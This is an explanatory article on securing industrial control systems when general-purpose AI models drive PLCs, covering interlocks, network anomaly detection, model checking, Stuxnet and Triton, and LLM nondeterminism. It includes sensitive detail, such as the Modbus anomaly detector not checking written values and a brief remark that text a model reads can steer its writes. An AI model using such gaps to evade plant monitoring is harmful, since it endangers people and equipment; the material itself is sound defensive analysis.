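# Industrial control security when the controller is a general-purpose AI model

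## Industrial controllers and the AI models now connected to them

Industrial control security is the practice of keeping the computers that run physical processes, such as water treatment, power generation and chemical production, from causing harm through fault or attack. Engineers developed its methods for controllers that run fixed code, which changes only with authorisation and can be inspected before use. Researchers and some vendors have begun to connect these controllers to general-purpose AI models. These models are trained on text and images about many subjects, take open-ended input, and contain no program written for the plant they act on. How much that matters depends on what the model can access and what separates it from the equipment.

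### Control loops, controllers and safety systems

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, breaks a typical OT system down into control loops. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a switch or a motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the effect and the loop repeats, which is why engineers call this feedback control.

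In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that continuously repeats a scan cycle. In each cycle, it reads sensor values into memory, runs its stored program once on them, and writes the results to its outputs. A scan usually takes a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds.

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested language models on commands to a heated mixing tank. A simple version of such a tank has an inlet valve, which lets liquid in, an electric heater and two sensors. One sensor measures the level as a percentage of a full tank, and the other measures the temperature. The level must not go above 95%, and the temperature must not go above 90 °C.

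Suppose the temperature setpoint is 60 °C and the program gives the heater 4% of its full power for every degree of shortfall. At 50 °C the heater runs at 40%, and at 58 °C it runs at 8%. Most industrial loops use a fuller version of this rule, known as PID control after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

Here e is the setpoint minus the measured value, and u is the command to the actuator. The first term is the rule just described. The second adds up past error, which closes the small gap the first tends to leave. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the loop by choosing the three constants.

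The formula doesn't include the 90 °C limit, so if someone enters a setpoint of 92 °C, the loop will heat the tank towards 92 °C. Engineers therefore add interlocks, which are rules built into the control system that block or force an action under a stated condition. On the tank, one interlock keeps the inlet valve shut once the level reaches 95%, and another keeps the heater off once the temperature reaches 90 °C.

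Interlocks often run in the same PLC as the ordinary control program and rely on the same sensors, so one failed sensor or one intruder in the PLC can defeat both. Hazardous processes therefore also have a safety instrumented system (SIS). It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. An SIS on the tank would close a second valve on the inlet pipe or cut the heater's power supply, regardless of the PLC's commands.

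One level above the PLC, operators watch the process and change setpoints through a screen called a human-machine interface. In a refinery or chemical works, the screen belongs to a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates many local controllers on one site. Operators of pipelines, water networks and power grids, which cover long distances, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. In NIST's example, the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints as needed. Software can also change setpoints, as in the nested loops NIST describes, where the output of one loop becomes the setpoint of another. Much of the AI now entering plants works at the same supervisory level, changing setpoints and leaving fast control to the PLC.

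### Levels and zones

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks devices by their distance from the physical process. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used it to map where AI appears in industry. The table gives their levels and examples, with the mixing tank added.

| Level | Equipment | On the mixing tank | AI uses listed by the agencies |
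|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, inlet valve, heater | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production management, archives of past readings | The archive of levels and temperatures | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
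| 4–5 | Business networks | Ordering and planning | Language models and agents for business workflows, analysis of OT data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the plant has exported.

The levels suggest where to divide the network into security zones. A zone is a group of devices that share a level of trust, and traffic between zones passes only through controlled connections. NIST recommends keeping the most critical communications in the most secure layer and putting a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone, between the corporate network and the plant so that no traffic passes directly between them. Some sites also install a unidirectional gateway, which lets data out of the plant network but not in. An accountant can then look up yesterday's tank temperatures in a copy held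 outside the plant network but cannot open a connection to the PLC.

A language model on the business side of such a gateway can analyse data from the tank but cannot control the tank. Before a model can change setpoints, someone has to build it a path to the control side.

### From text to action

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It replies to an input, called a prompt, one word fragment at a time. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build some randomness into this step, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The model itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary programs that run when the model's output names them in an agreed format.

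*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind built for factory machines. The agent connects to the PLC through OPC UA, an industrial communication standard. A server on the PLC exposes its variables as numbered nodes that other programs can read or overwrite. The prompt lists these nodes with their names and data types. The model has one tool to read a node, one to write a value to it, and one to adjust the value by an amount or a percentage, so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

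The team also put the system on a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire with a robot arm. An operator says, in German, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed." A speech recogniser turns this into text and passes it to a model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a local computer. The model outputs two tool calls. One specifies the application-speed node and an adjustment of 20 percent, and the other specifies writing "Apply Coating" into a variable that the PLC checks for known job names. Ordinary code then opens the OPC UA connection and makes both changes, the PLC sends the matching job number to the robot, and the model composes a spoken confirmation. The model's control over the arm is limited to picking a stored sequence and changing a number that the sequence uses.

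Before moving to the coating machine, Hofmann and colleagues tried 50 typed commands on a demonstration PLC with four variables. They counted a command as correct only if every affected variable ended up with the right value. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each got 48 right, GPT-5 mini got 49, and two models with downloadable weights got 45 each. GPT-5 mini's only miss was to ask for confirmation, which would hardly count as a failure in a plant. But GPT-5, told to reduce the motor speed by 10, raised it by 10 because it passed the adjustment tool 10 instead of −10. Sign errors like this were the most common fault, with nine cases. Another model ran its tools twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer errors. On the mixing tank, though, a sign error would turn a request to lower an 82 °C setpoint by 10 into a well-formed command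 for 92 °C, and only the interlock or the SIS would then hold the tank at its limit.

Taukoor and colleagues observe that this design has no safety check between the model and the controller. Hofmann and colleagues themselves say that safety levels or human approval could be added.

A narrow learned controller differs from a language model, although vendors describe both as AI. Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. A learned controller for the tank would have two inputs, level and temperature, and two outputs, valve position and heater power. Its choice of heater power at 71 °C might surprise its designers, but it could not start a cleaning cycle. A maintenance note could not affect it, because it has no text input. A language model with a write tool can write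 any value the tool accepts to any variable in its dictionary, in any order, and any text it reads can lead it to do so.

### Who is using what in late 2026

Narrow models have gone furthest into heavy industry. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put several reinforcement-learning controllers in charge of the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa calls them AI agents, a term used in reinforcement learning long before language models. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, Yokogawa trained the controllers on a detailed simulator of the plant, introduced them to the unit section by section, and connected them to the existing DCS, leaving its safety and interlock functions intact. The article reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5%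 in electric power. The Aramco executive it quotes mentions efficiency only in general terms, without figures.

Language models in control rooms mostly advise. Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, released its Experion Operations Assistant in April 2026. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), the product uses language models to analyse site data in real time and warn operators of trouble. The article reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came an average of 5–10 minutes before the alarm. Honeywell (2025) had earlier reported five forecast events, with an average lead of 12 minutes, for one unit at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Five events is a small number, and neither account gives the number of false warnings. The refinery's general manager, Raphael Duflos, was more careful than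 Honeywell and said only that the company believed the assistant "could contribute to safer operations".

Honeywell's next product, Experion Cognition, can act in closed loop, for example by replacing the reading of a drifting sensor with a calculated value. Its small language model is used beforehand to turn written procedures into automated instructions, which the plant's experts then verify. Honeywell's Colin Hams said in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) that "we're not generating this on the fly at runtime". A colleague, in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), described the system as enacting changes that the user has approved. By Honeywell's account, then, the model helps write the rules but does not control the plant while it runs.

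Drifting sensors are a fair test of the more ambitious alternative, in which a model monitors the plant live. The Swedish research institute RISE asked AI agents to monitor a simulated timber dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reported in November 2026 that none of the agents noticed when a moisture sensor slowly went wrong, and the simulated timber was damaged. This was one fault in a simulator, so it is weak evidence of how often such agents would miss one. The equivalent fault on the mixing tank would be a level sensor that reads 80% when the tank is at 95%, and an interlock that relies on that sensor would not detect the error either.

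Other large suppliers are at a similar stage. Emerson's agents for power and water plants monitor and recommend, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, and the agent functions that Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December work on simulation and planning software. Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise plan to go a little further, with agents that "recommend or initiate" corrective actions while staff keep control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* reports that agents across the market coordinate work and recommend steps, and that their use in production remains limited.

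Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" with Honeywell in live production at its Ruwais site. It cited a potential 20% gain in efficiency but did not say what kind of model it had used, or on which equipment. In November, WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) still described the project as a completed proof of concept, so the project is weak evidence that a language model controls anything at Ruwais.

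Clear cases of a general-purpose model sending commands to real equipment come mainly from research sites and exhibitions. Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controllers, announced a trade-fair exhibit in which a language model turns spoken commands into movements of an industrial robot that plays chess against visitors (Beckhoff, 2026). At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, a language-model agent runs experiments on the machine itself.

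*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes the case closest to an ordinary industrial plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant uses commercial equipment controlled by a PLC to supply the very dry air that industrial dry rooms need, and several research groups use it daily. The agents receive a description of the plant about 45,000 characters long, covering its sensors, their known faults and the lessons of past incidents. They may change setpoints, but unlike on the spray-coating machine, every change must first pass through a layer of fixed code that can refuse it. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band. These runs show a general-purpose model changing setpoints on working industrial equipment through such a layer, but fourteen runs on one test plant cannot show how the agents would behave over a year of shifts.

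## Enumerable behaviour and the protections that depend on it

The layer of fixed code at the Korean plant can reject a setpoint because engineers decided beforehand which ones it should reject. Much of industrial protection likewise depends on people being able to list what the equipment may do, or what may go wrong with it, so that people or machines can check events against the list.

A controller's behaviour is enumerable if engineers can list or exhaustively bound its possible commands and responses before it runs. Each scan of a PLC starts with inputs i and stored memory m, and ends with outputs o and new memory m′. More exactly, then, the PLC's behaviour is enumerable if engineers can write down in advance a set B that contains every step (i, m, o, m′) it can take and is narrow enough to settle the safety question at hand. Without the requirement that B be narrow, every controller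 would qualify, since "the heater will run at between 0 and 100% power" is true of any controller. B can be a table, or a rule that covers more cases than anyone could print.

### Sixty-four cases

Suppose the mixing tank has four on-off switches instead of its two sensors. One turns on when the level reaches 95%, one when liquid covers the heater, and one when the temperature reaches 90 °C. The fourth is the operator's run switch. The PLC keeps two bits of memory between scans, "filling" and "tripped". Four switches have 2⁴ = 16 combinations and two bits have 2² = 4, so a scan can start from 16 × 4 = 64 states.

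The program has three rules, which the PLC works through in order:

- Filling is true if the run switch is on, the level is below 95%, and either the tank was already filling or the heater is uncovered. The valve is open exactly when filling is true.
- Tripped becomes true when the temperature reaches 90 °C. It stays true until the operator turns the run switch off with the temperature back below 90 °C.
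- The heater is on if the run switch is on, liquid covers the heater, and tripped is false.

Each of the 64 cases then has one known output. Six of them, all with the run switch on, look like this:

| Level at 95% | Heater covered | Temperature at 90 °C | Filling before | Tripped before | Valve | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | Open | Off |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Open | On |
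| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Shut | On |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shut | Off |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Shut | Off |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | Shut | Off |

The valve opens in 12 of the 64 cases, and in all 12 the level is below 95%. The heater runs in four, and in all four the temperature is below 90 °C. The last row describes a tank that is nearly full but too low to cover its heater, so a switch must be broken. The list includes all 16 cases with this contradiction.

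With real sensors, the table gets too long to print. A 16-bit level reading and a 16-bit temperature reading have 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. But for every combination in which the level reading is 95% or more, the program ends the scan with the valve shut. An engineer can confirm this from the code without checking each case.

### Determinism, finite states, predictability and correctness

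A deterministic controller always gives the same output for the same inputs and memory. Behaviour can be enumerable without being deterministic. For example, a program that picks at random between two identical pumps to even out the wear is not deterministic, but engineers can list both choices and check that each is safe. Determinism alone also doesn't provide such a list, because switching off the randomness in a language model would make its replies repeatable without listing them.

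For a controller's behaviour to be enumerable, somebody must be able to find a rule that covers its possible states. Having finitely many states is not enough, because every digital computer has finitely many. Ten 16-bit readings have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to list one by one.

Predictability concerns what will happen next. Nobody can predict when the operator will turn the run switch, but the table gives the response whenever it happens. An experienced shift worker may be quite predictable, but no table lists everything that person might do.

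A complete list can also be wrong. If a technician mounts the level switch at 98%, all 64 rows stay the same and the tank fills past its limit. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008. A software update on one computer reset data in the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours, which would have been a reasonable response if the water had been low. The advantage of a list is that people can look for such errors before they cause problems.

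### Permitted software

Application allowlisting applies the idea to programs. An administrator lists the programs that may run on a computer, and the computer refuses all others. The list can identify each program by its cryptographic hash, a short number that a fixed formula computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and the formula is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. Before a program starts, the allowlisting software computes its hash and checks it against the list. Malware copied onto the tank's operator screen would not start, because its hash would not be on the list.

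Allowlisting works badly on an office computer, where people install new programs all the time. Stouffer and colleagues write that the set of applications on OT computers is "relatively static, making allowlisting practical". They advise plants to draw up the list with their vendors and test it before use, since wrongly blocking a program could stop production. NIST (2022) built a working example with allowlisting in two laboratory settings, one representing an assembly line and the other a chemical process.

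An allowlist guarantees that only listed files run, provided nobody has tampered with the list or the software that enforces it. It does not guarantee what a listed program does once it is running. For that, the plant relies on whoever inspected and tested the program before it was listed. An administrator could list the file that holds a language model, and checking its hash would show whether the file had changed, but not what the model will write.

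Many PLCs have a physical equivalent, a key switch that selects between programming and running modes. Stouffer and colleagues recommend leaving the PLC in a running or remote mode and removing the key, so that nobody can replace the inspected program without authorisation. They also recommend procedures for managing changes to control logic, because a badly tested change can disrupt a plant as much as a malicious one.

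### Normal network traffic

Permitted programs can still send harmful messages, so plants also watch the network. According to Stouffer and colleagues, OT traffic is usually "more deterministic" than office traffic, meaning repeatable, predictable and designed. Firewall rules rely on the traffic being designed. Stouffer and colleagues advise permitting connections only between neighbouring levels of the plant, and they extend the same concept to architectures based on ISA/IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial control security. An administrator writes these rules by hand, but a list of normal messages is far longer, and software can learn it by monitoring traffic.

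Goldenberg and Wool (2013), in *Accurate modeling of Modbus/TCP for intrusion detection in SCADA systems*, worked out how to do this for Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol. In Modbus, the operator's screen sends a query and the PLC sends a response, and the protocol does not verify who sent the query. The screen repeats the same queries in the same order, sometimes many times a second, so Goldenberg and Wool modelled the traffic with each PLC as a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states with a defined move for every message. In normal traffic the moves form a loop. If the tank's screen queries the level and then the temperature, the loop has four messages, two queries and two responses.

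The software reduces each message to a 33-bit symbol. One bit separates queries from responses, eight bits give the type of operation, 16 give the address of the first item of data, and eight give the number of items. To find the length of the loop, the software guesses a length n of 2, builds an automaton from the first two messages, and runs it on further traffic. It then computes

P = normal messages / all messages

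and if P is too low, it adds two to n and tries again. The right threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true loop has k distinct messages. An automaton with n < k messages recognises n out of every k, so P = n/k. Since k is at least n + 1, this can never exceed n/(n + 1). When n = k, the automaton recognises everything and P = 1. So the software accepts the first n for which P is greater than n/(n + 1). On the tank, n = 2 gives P = 2/4, which is below 2/3, and n = 4 gives P = 1, which is above 4/5. About 100 captured messages are enough for a short loop.

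After learning the loop, the system counts repeated and out-of-sequence messages, which usually come from network congestion or recording faults. It raises an alarm only for a symbol that never appeared during learning.

Goldenberg and Wool tested the system on live traffic from the network that controls the electricity supply at Tel Aviv University. Over 20 hours in January 2012, unknown messages made up at most 0.39% of any PLC's traffic. Most came in two bursts, which the facility manager traced to technicians' troubleshooting. Over another 111 hours that June, five of the seven PLCs produced no unknown messages.

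PLC number 1 was harder to model. In June, 0.4% of its messages were unknown because the screen also ran one routine every 15 minutes to average some counters and another every 24 hours to reset them. A single automaton covering the whole day would have needed about 9.6 million states and more than a day of clean traffic to learn from. Goldenberg and Wool instead passed the unknown messages to a second automaton that had learned the slower routine. Together, the two automata had 418 states and reduced the unknown messages from 176,000 to 1,982, or 0.0045% of the total. That was still about 18 an hour from one PLC over 110 hours, and Goldenberg and Wool believed that none of them was related to an intrusion.

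The software is therefore guaranteed to raise an alarm for any kind of message it did not record while learning. The recording may not include everything the screen legitimately does, so a rare emergency command missing from it would set off a false alarm. The guarantee also does not cover the value in a message, because the 33-bit symbol has no field for it. If the tank's screen regularly writes a temperature setpoint, a write of 92 °C has the same symbol as a write of 60 °C. The trial measured false alarms much better than detection, because Goldenberg and Wool did not want to inject attacks into a working power system and had only one site to study.

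Later research found more examples of regular traffic and more exceptions to it. *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks* (2018) cites several studies that found periodic traffic, and reports that the automaton method also worked on a Siemens protocol. But Kleinmann and Wool, in *A Statechart-Based Anomaly Detection Model for Multi-Threaded SCADA Systems*, found that when a screen interleaves several loops, a single automaton typically becomes very large and gives many false alarms. They proposed one automaton per loop, with a selector that sorts the messages. Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication*, describe malware that standard detection methods struggle to catch because it poses as a legitimate process and sends only valid messages.

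In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on behavioural anomaly detection and on AI in operational technology. NIST published the draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) on 21 September and closed the comment period on 30 November. Its list of the main changes includes more guidance on network monitoring but does not mention AI.

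### Proofs that cover every case

Model checking covers everything a controller's program could do, while a network monitor can only observe what the controller has done so far. A model checker is software that takes a program and a precisely stated requirement. Darvas, Blanco Viñuela and Majzik describe it as rigorously checking the requirement for each combination of inputs. If the requirement can fail, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a specific set of inputs that makes it fail.

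The particle physics laboratory CERN developed PLCverif, a model-checking platform for PLCs. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez explain in *PLCverif* that CERN wanted to go beyond testing because wrong PLC logic can damage property or the environment and in some cases injure people. The tool translates PLC code into a mathematical model. Engineers state each requirement by filling in a ready-made sentence pattern, so they don't have to write temporal logic formulas. Slides on the tool (CERN, 2016) give the example of a safety PLC that allows or forbids each test at a test plant for superconducting magnets.

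The mixing tank shows what such a check adds. Take the requirement "whenever the level is at 95%, the valve is shut at the end of the scan". The program above satisfies it in all 32 cases where the level switch is on. Suppose a programmer had rearranged the rule for filling slightly, so that filling is true if the run switch is on and either the heater is uncovered, or the tank was already filling and the level is below 95%. The new rule behaves identically as long as the switches work. A model checker would reject it and give a counterexample in which the level is at 95%, the heater is uncovered, and the run switch is on. The valve then opens on a nearly full tank. Eight of the 64 cases fail in this way, all with contradictory switches. A tester filling and emptying a tank with working switches would never see these cases, but one stuck switch would be enough to cause an overflow.

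Real programs have too many cases to check one by one, so the tools first shrink the model. The temperature switch and the tripped bit don't affect the tank's valve, so leaving them out reduces the 64 cases to 16 without changing the answer. Even so, the number of combinations remains one of the main obstacles to checking large PLC programs.

The people who write the requirements should not also verify the program. *Formal Verification as a Service* (2025) describes separate teams for the two jobs, following a recommendation in IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries. It also reports on a safety-critical system at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, that contained functions whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret. An engineer can't verify a complete program without knowing exactly what each part does, so the researchers first had to reconstruct those functions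 using simulation and formal verification.

Model checking gives the firmest guarantee of the protections described here because it proves that the program meets the requirement in every case, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers therefore use it where failure is most expensive. In *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, Fernández, Darvas and colleagues applied it to the interlocks that protect the experimental fusion reactor ITER. But the proof holds only if the mathematical model matches the code, the requirement is the right one, and the PLC is running the program that the team checked.

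### Deviations and safeguards

Before anyone can write a requirement, someone has to work out what could go wrong. In a hazard analysis, a team of process engineers, control engineers and operators goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low, absent or reversed. In a common version of the method, known as HAZOP, the team combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as level, temperature and flow. A short analysis of the tank might look like this:

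| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Inlet valve sticks open | Overflow | SIS closes the second inlet valve |
| Less level | Supply runs out | Heater runs dry | Interlock keeps an uncovered heater off |
| More temperature | Operator enters a setpoint of 92 °C | Tank passes 90 °C | Interlock, then the SIS |
| Reverse flow | Supply pressure drops | Tank contents enter the supply pipe | None yet; the team adds a non-return valve |

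*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the sequence that IEC 61511 prescribes. The team carries out this assessment first, then allocates safety functions to layers of protection and writes a specification for the SIS before anyone designs it. The assessment also determines how reliable each safety function has to be.

The resulting guarantee covers only the deviations on the list, each of which has a safeguard. Some of the incidents that Stouffer and colleagues collected would be hard to anticipate with guide words like these. At one site, someone sent a routine query to every device on the network to see which would answer, and a nine-foot robot arm swung around 180 degrees, although its controller had been on standby. At NASA, a security patch and the restart that followed stopped a large engineering oven and interfered with its alarms. A fire destroyed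 the spacecraft hardware inside, and nobody discovered it for three and a half hours.

Hazard analysis depends less on an enumerable controller than the other protections do. The team lists what can happen to the tank's level and temperature, and a safeguard that responds to the level works whatever caused the level to rise. Listing the causes does depend on an enumerable controller. When the controller runs fixed code, the team can read from the program which commands it gives and when, and add a few ways the hardware might fail. If nobody can bound the controller's commands, they become a possible cause in almost every row of the analysis. The team also loses its basis for estimating how often the safeguards will have to act, and for ruling out awkward combinations, such as a controller that fills and heats the tank at the worst possible moment.

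### When the plant runs a different program

Attackers have twice targeted the link between a list of behaviours and the program it describes. Stuxnet, a Windows worm discovered in July 2010, spread indiscriminately but damaged only particular industrial systems, those controlling uranium centrifuges in Iran. It altered the code on the programmable logic controllers and hid the change from engineers who read the program back. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. That system ran on three processors in parallel. According to Stouffer and colleagues, the processors detected that their code no longer matched, and the system shut the process down safely.

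A model checker's proof would not have protected either plant once the attackers had changed the code, because the proof applied only to the program the engineers had approved. Similarly, if someone had replaced the program on the mixing tank, all 64 rows would still have described the original program correctly, but the tank would have been running a different one.

Engineers can fix this kind of failure because the approved program still exists and they can compare the running one with it. The processors at the Saudi plant made a crude comparison of this sort among themselves, which was enough to trigger the shutdown. Hashes, key switches and change procedures serve the same purpose. Stouffer and colleagues suggest reviewing the logic of an SIS at fixed intervals for unintended changes. If the programs differ, engineers restore the approved one and the old guarantees hold again.

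A controller with no list of accepted commands can fail without being tampered with. Suppose a general-purpose model runs the tank, its file matches the approved hash, and no intruder has been near it, but it opens the inlet valve at 94%. The engineers can confirm that this is the model they installed, but they have no table or rule for deciding whether they had accepted that command. Restoring the approved file changes nothing because it is already running. Stuxnet and Triton are therefore good evidence that a list needs a guard on the program it describes, not that lists don't work. Such a guard doesn't help when there is no list.

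### Plants that were never fully listed

Many engineers would object that real plants are less orderly than this description suggests. Technicians make changes without recording them. Operators switch loops to manual, enter setpoints that nobody foresaw, and bypass interlocks during maintenance. If plants have always run without a complete list of their possible behaviours, an AI model that lacks one may not be a new problem.

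The evidence largely supports the objection. Technicians upgraded the Tel Aviv system between the two recordings, adding a PLC and changing the message loops of two others, so the January lists were out of date by June. The monitoring also helped to identify a misconfigured PLC. This was one small network with a cooperative facility manager. *Timing Patterns and Correlations in Spontaneous SCADA Traffic* notes that more recent studies of production data have found more traffic that follows no cycle. US agencies acknowledged in April 2026 that operators have limited visibility into their OT networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*. After a pipeline failure killed three people in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, investigators recommended testing changes to the control system's database on a separate system first, which suggests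 that the industry was not already doing so.

Components such as the program in a PLC, an interlock or the logic of an SIS are enumerable, but whole plants are not. Engineers can list what these components do, and they rely on them because they can't list what people will do. An operator may type 92 °C at any time, for any reason. Engineers don't need to anticipate the reason when they design the heater's interlock, because the interlock's own behaviour can be written in one line. Out-of-date records are also a different problem from records that nobody could have written. At Tel Aviv, the software needed about 100 messages to learn a new short loop, and the technicians' interventions stood out because they broke an existing pattern.

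The comparison with human operators partly supports the case for AI models. A model that types setpoints into the operator's screen replaces a person whose behaviour was never enumerable, and the interlocks and the SIS stay in place. But if the model replaces the PLC program and the interlocks that run in the same PLC, the plant loses components whose behaviour engineers could list. Only the SIS would then have a known response to a level of 95% in the tank.

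## Why a general-purpose model's behaviour cannot be listed in advance

The worry about general-purpose models in control loops comes down to a short argument:

1. Conventional guarantees about a controller rest on enumerable behaviour.
2. A general-purpose model's behaviour is not enumerable.
3. So those guarantees do not carry over to a general-purpose model.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it applies only to guarantees about the controller's own commands, such as a model checker's proof that the inlet valve is shut at 95%. It doesn't affect an SIS that cuts the heater's power at 90 °C whatever the controller does. It also doesn't imply that the model will control the plant badly. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a language model set the power of two laboratory heaters, with a checking step that sent faulty proposals back to it.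 The model held the average temperature about as well as PID control did. But the PID rule fits on one line, and an engineer can work out its response to any reading before switching it on, whereas the engineer has to run the language model to find out how it responds.

Computer security researchers defend the first premise in similar terms. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) starts from the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for any of a system's protections to hold. In conventional systems these components are deterministic. For example, once a processor marks a region of memory as data, it never runs anything stored there. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what anyone could build on a marker that worked only most of the time. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification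 for controlling what AI agents do, likewise says that traditional application security assumes code that follows its specification deterministically, and that agents break this assumption.

Both works emphasise determinism, which is different from being able to list a system's behaviour in advance. The difference matters because engineers can remove most of the randomness from a language model. If randomness were the only problem, the second premise would no longer hold once they had done so.

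### Variation that a plant can remove

A language model computes a score for every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. Ordinary code then turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the mixing tank's agent is halfway through writing a setpoint command, and only two continuations are in play, "60" with a score of 5 and "65" with a score of 3. At T = 1 the agent writes 65 about 12% of the time. At T = 0.5 it does so about 2% of the time. "Temperature zero" means always taking the token with the highest score, which here is 60.

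A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that ought to make it repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that researchers sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

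The cause is rounding: computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes prompts from many users together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. When the server gets busier, the batch grows and the last digits of the scores shift. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can swap them, so prompts that other users send at the same moment can change the reply.

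*MarginGate* (2026) later counted these swaps in five models and found that batch size alone changed 0.3–1.3% of tokens, counting only steps where the two runs had matched until then. If each token had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, a 200-token reply would differ 45% of the time, rising to 93% at a 1.3% chance. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured a lower rate on a small model, with 62 changes in 32,640 steps. All 62 occurred where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Rounding would therefore not turn a setpoint of 60 into 65 if 60 scored clearly higher.

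A change to one word early in a model's reply can change the rest of the reply. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of 500 tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Some of that spread may come from the tools rather than the model.

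Engineers can fix the rounding problem. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% and let users fix the random seed, so that even replies above temperature zero repeat. The plant would also have to keep the same hardware, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change the replies.

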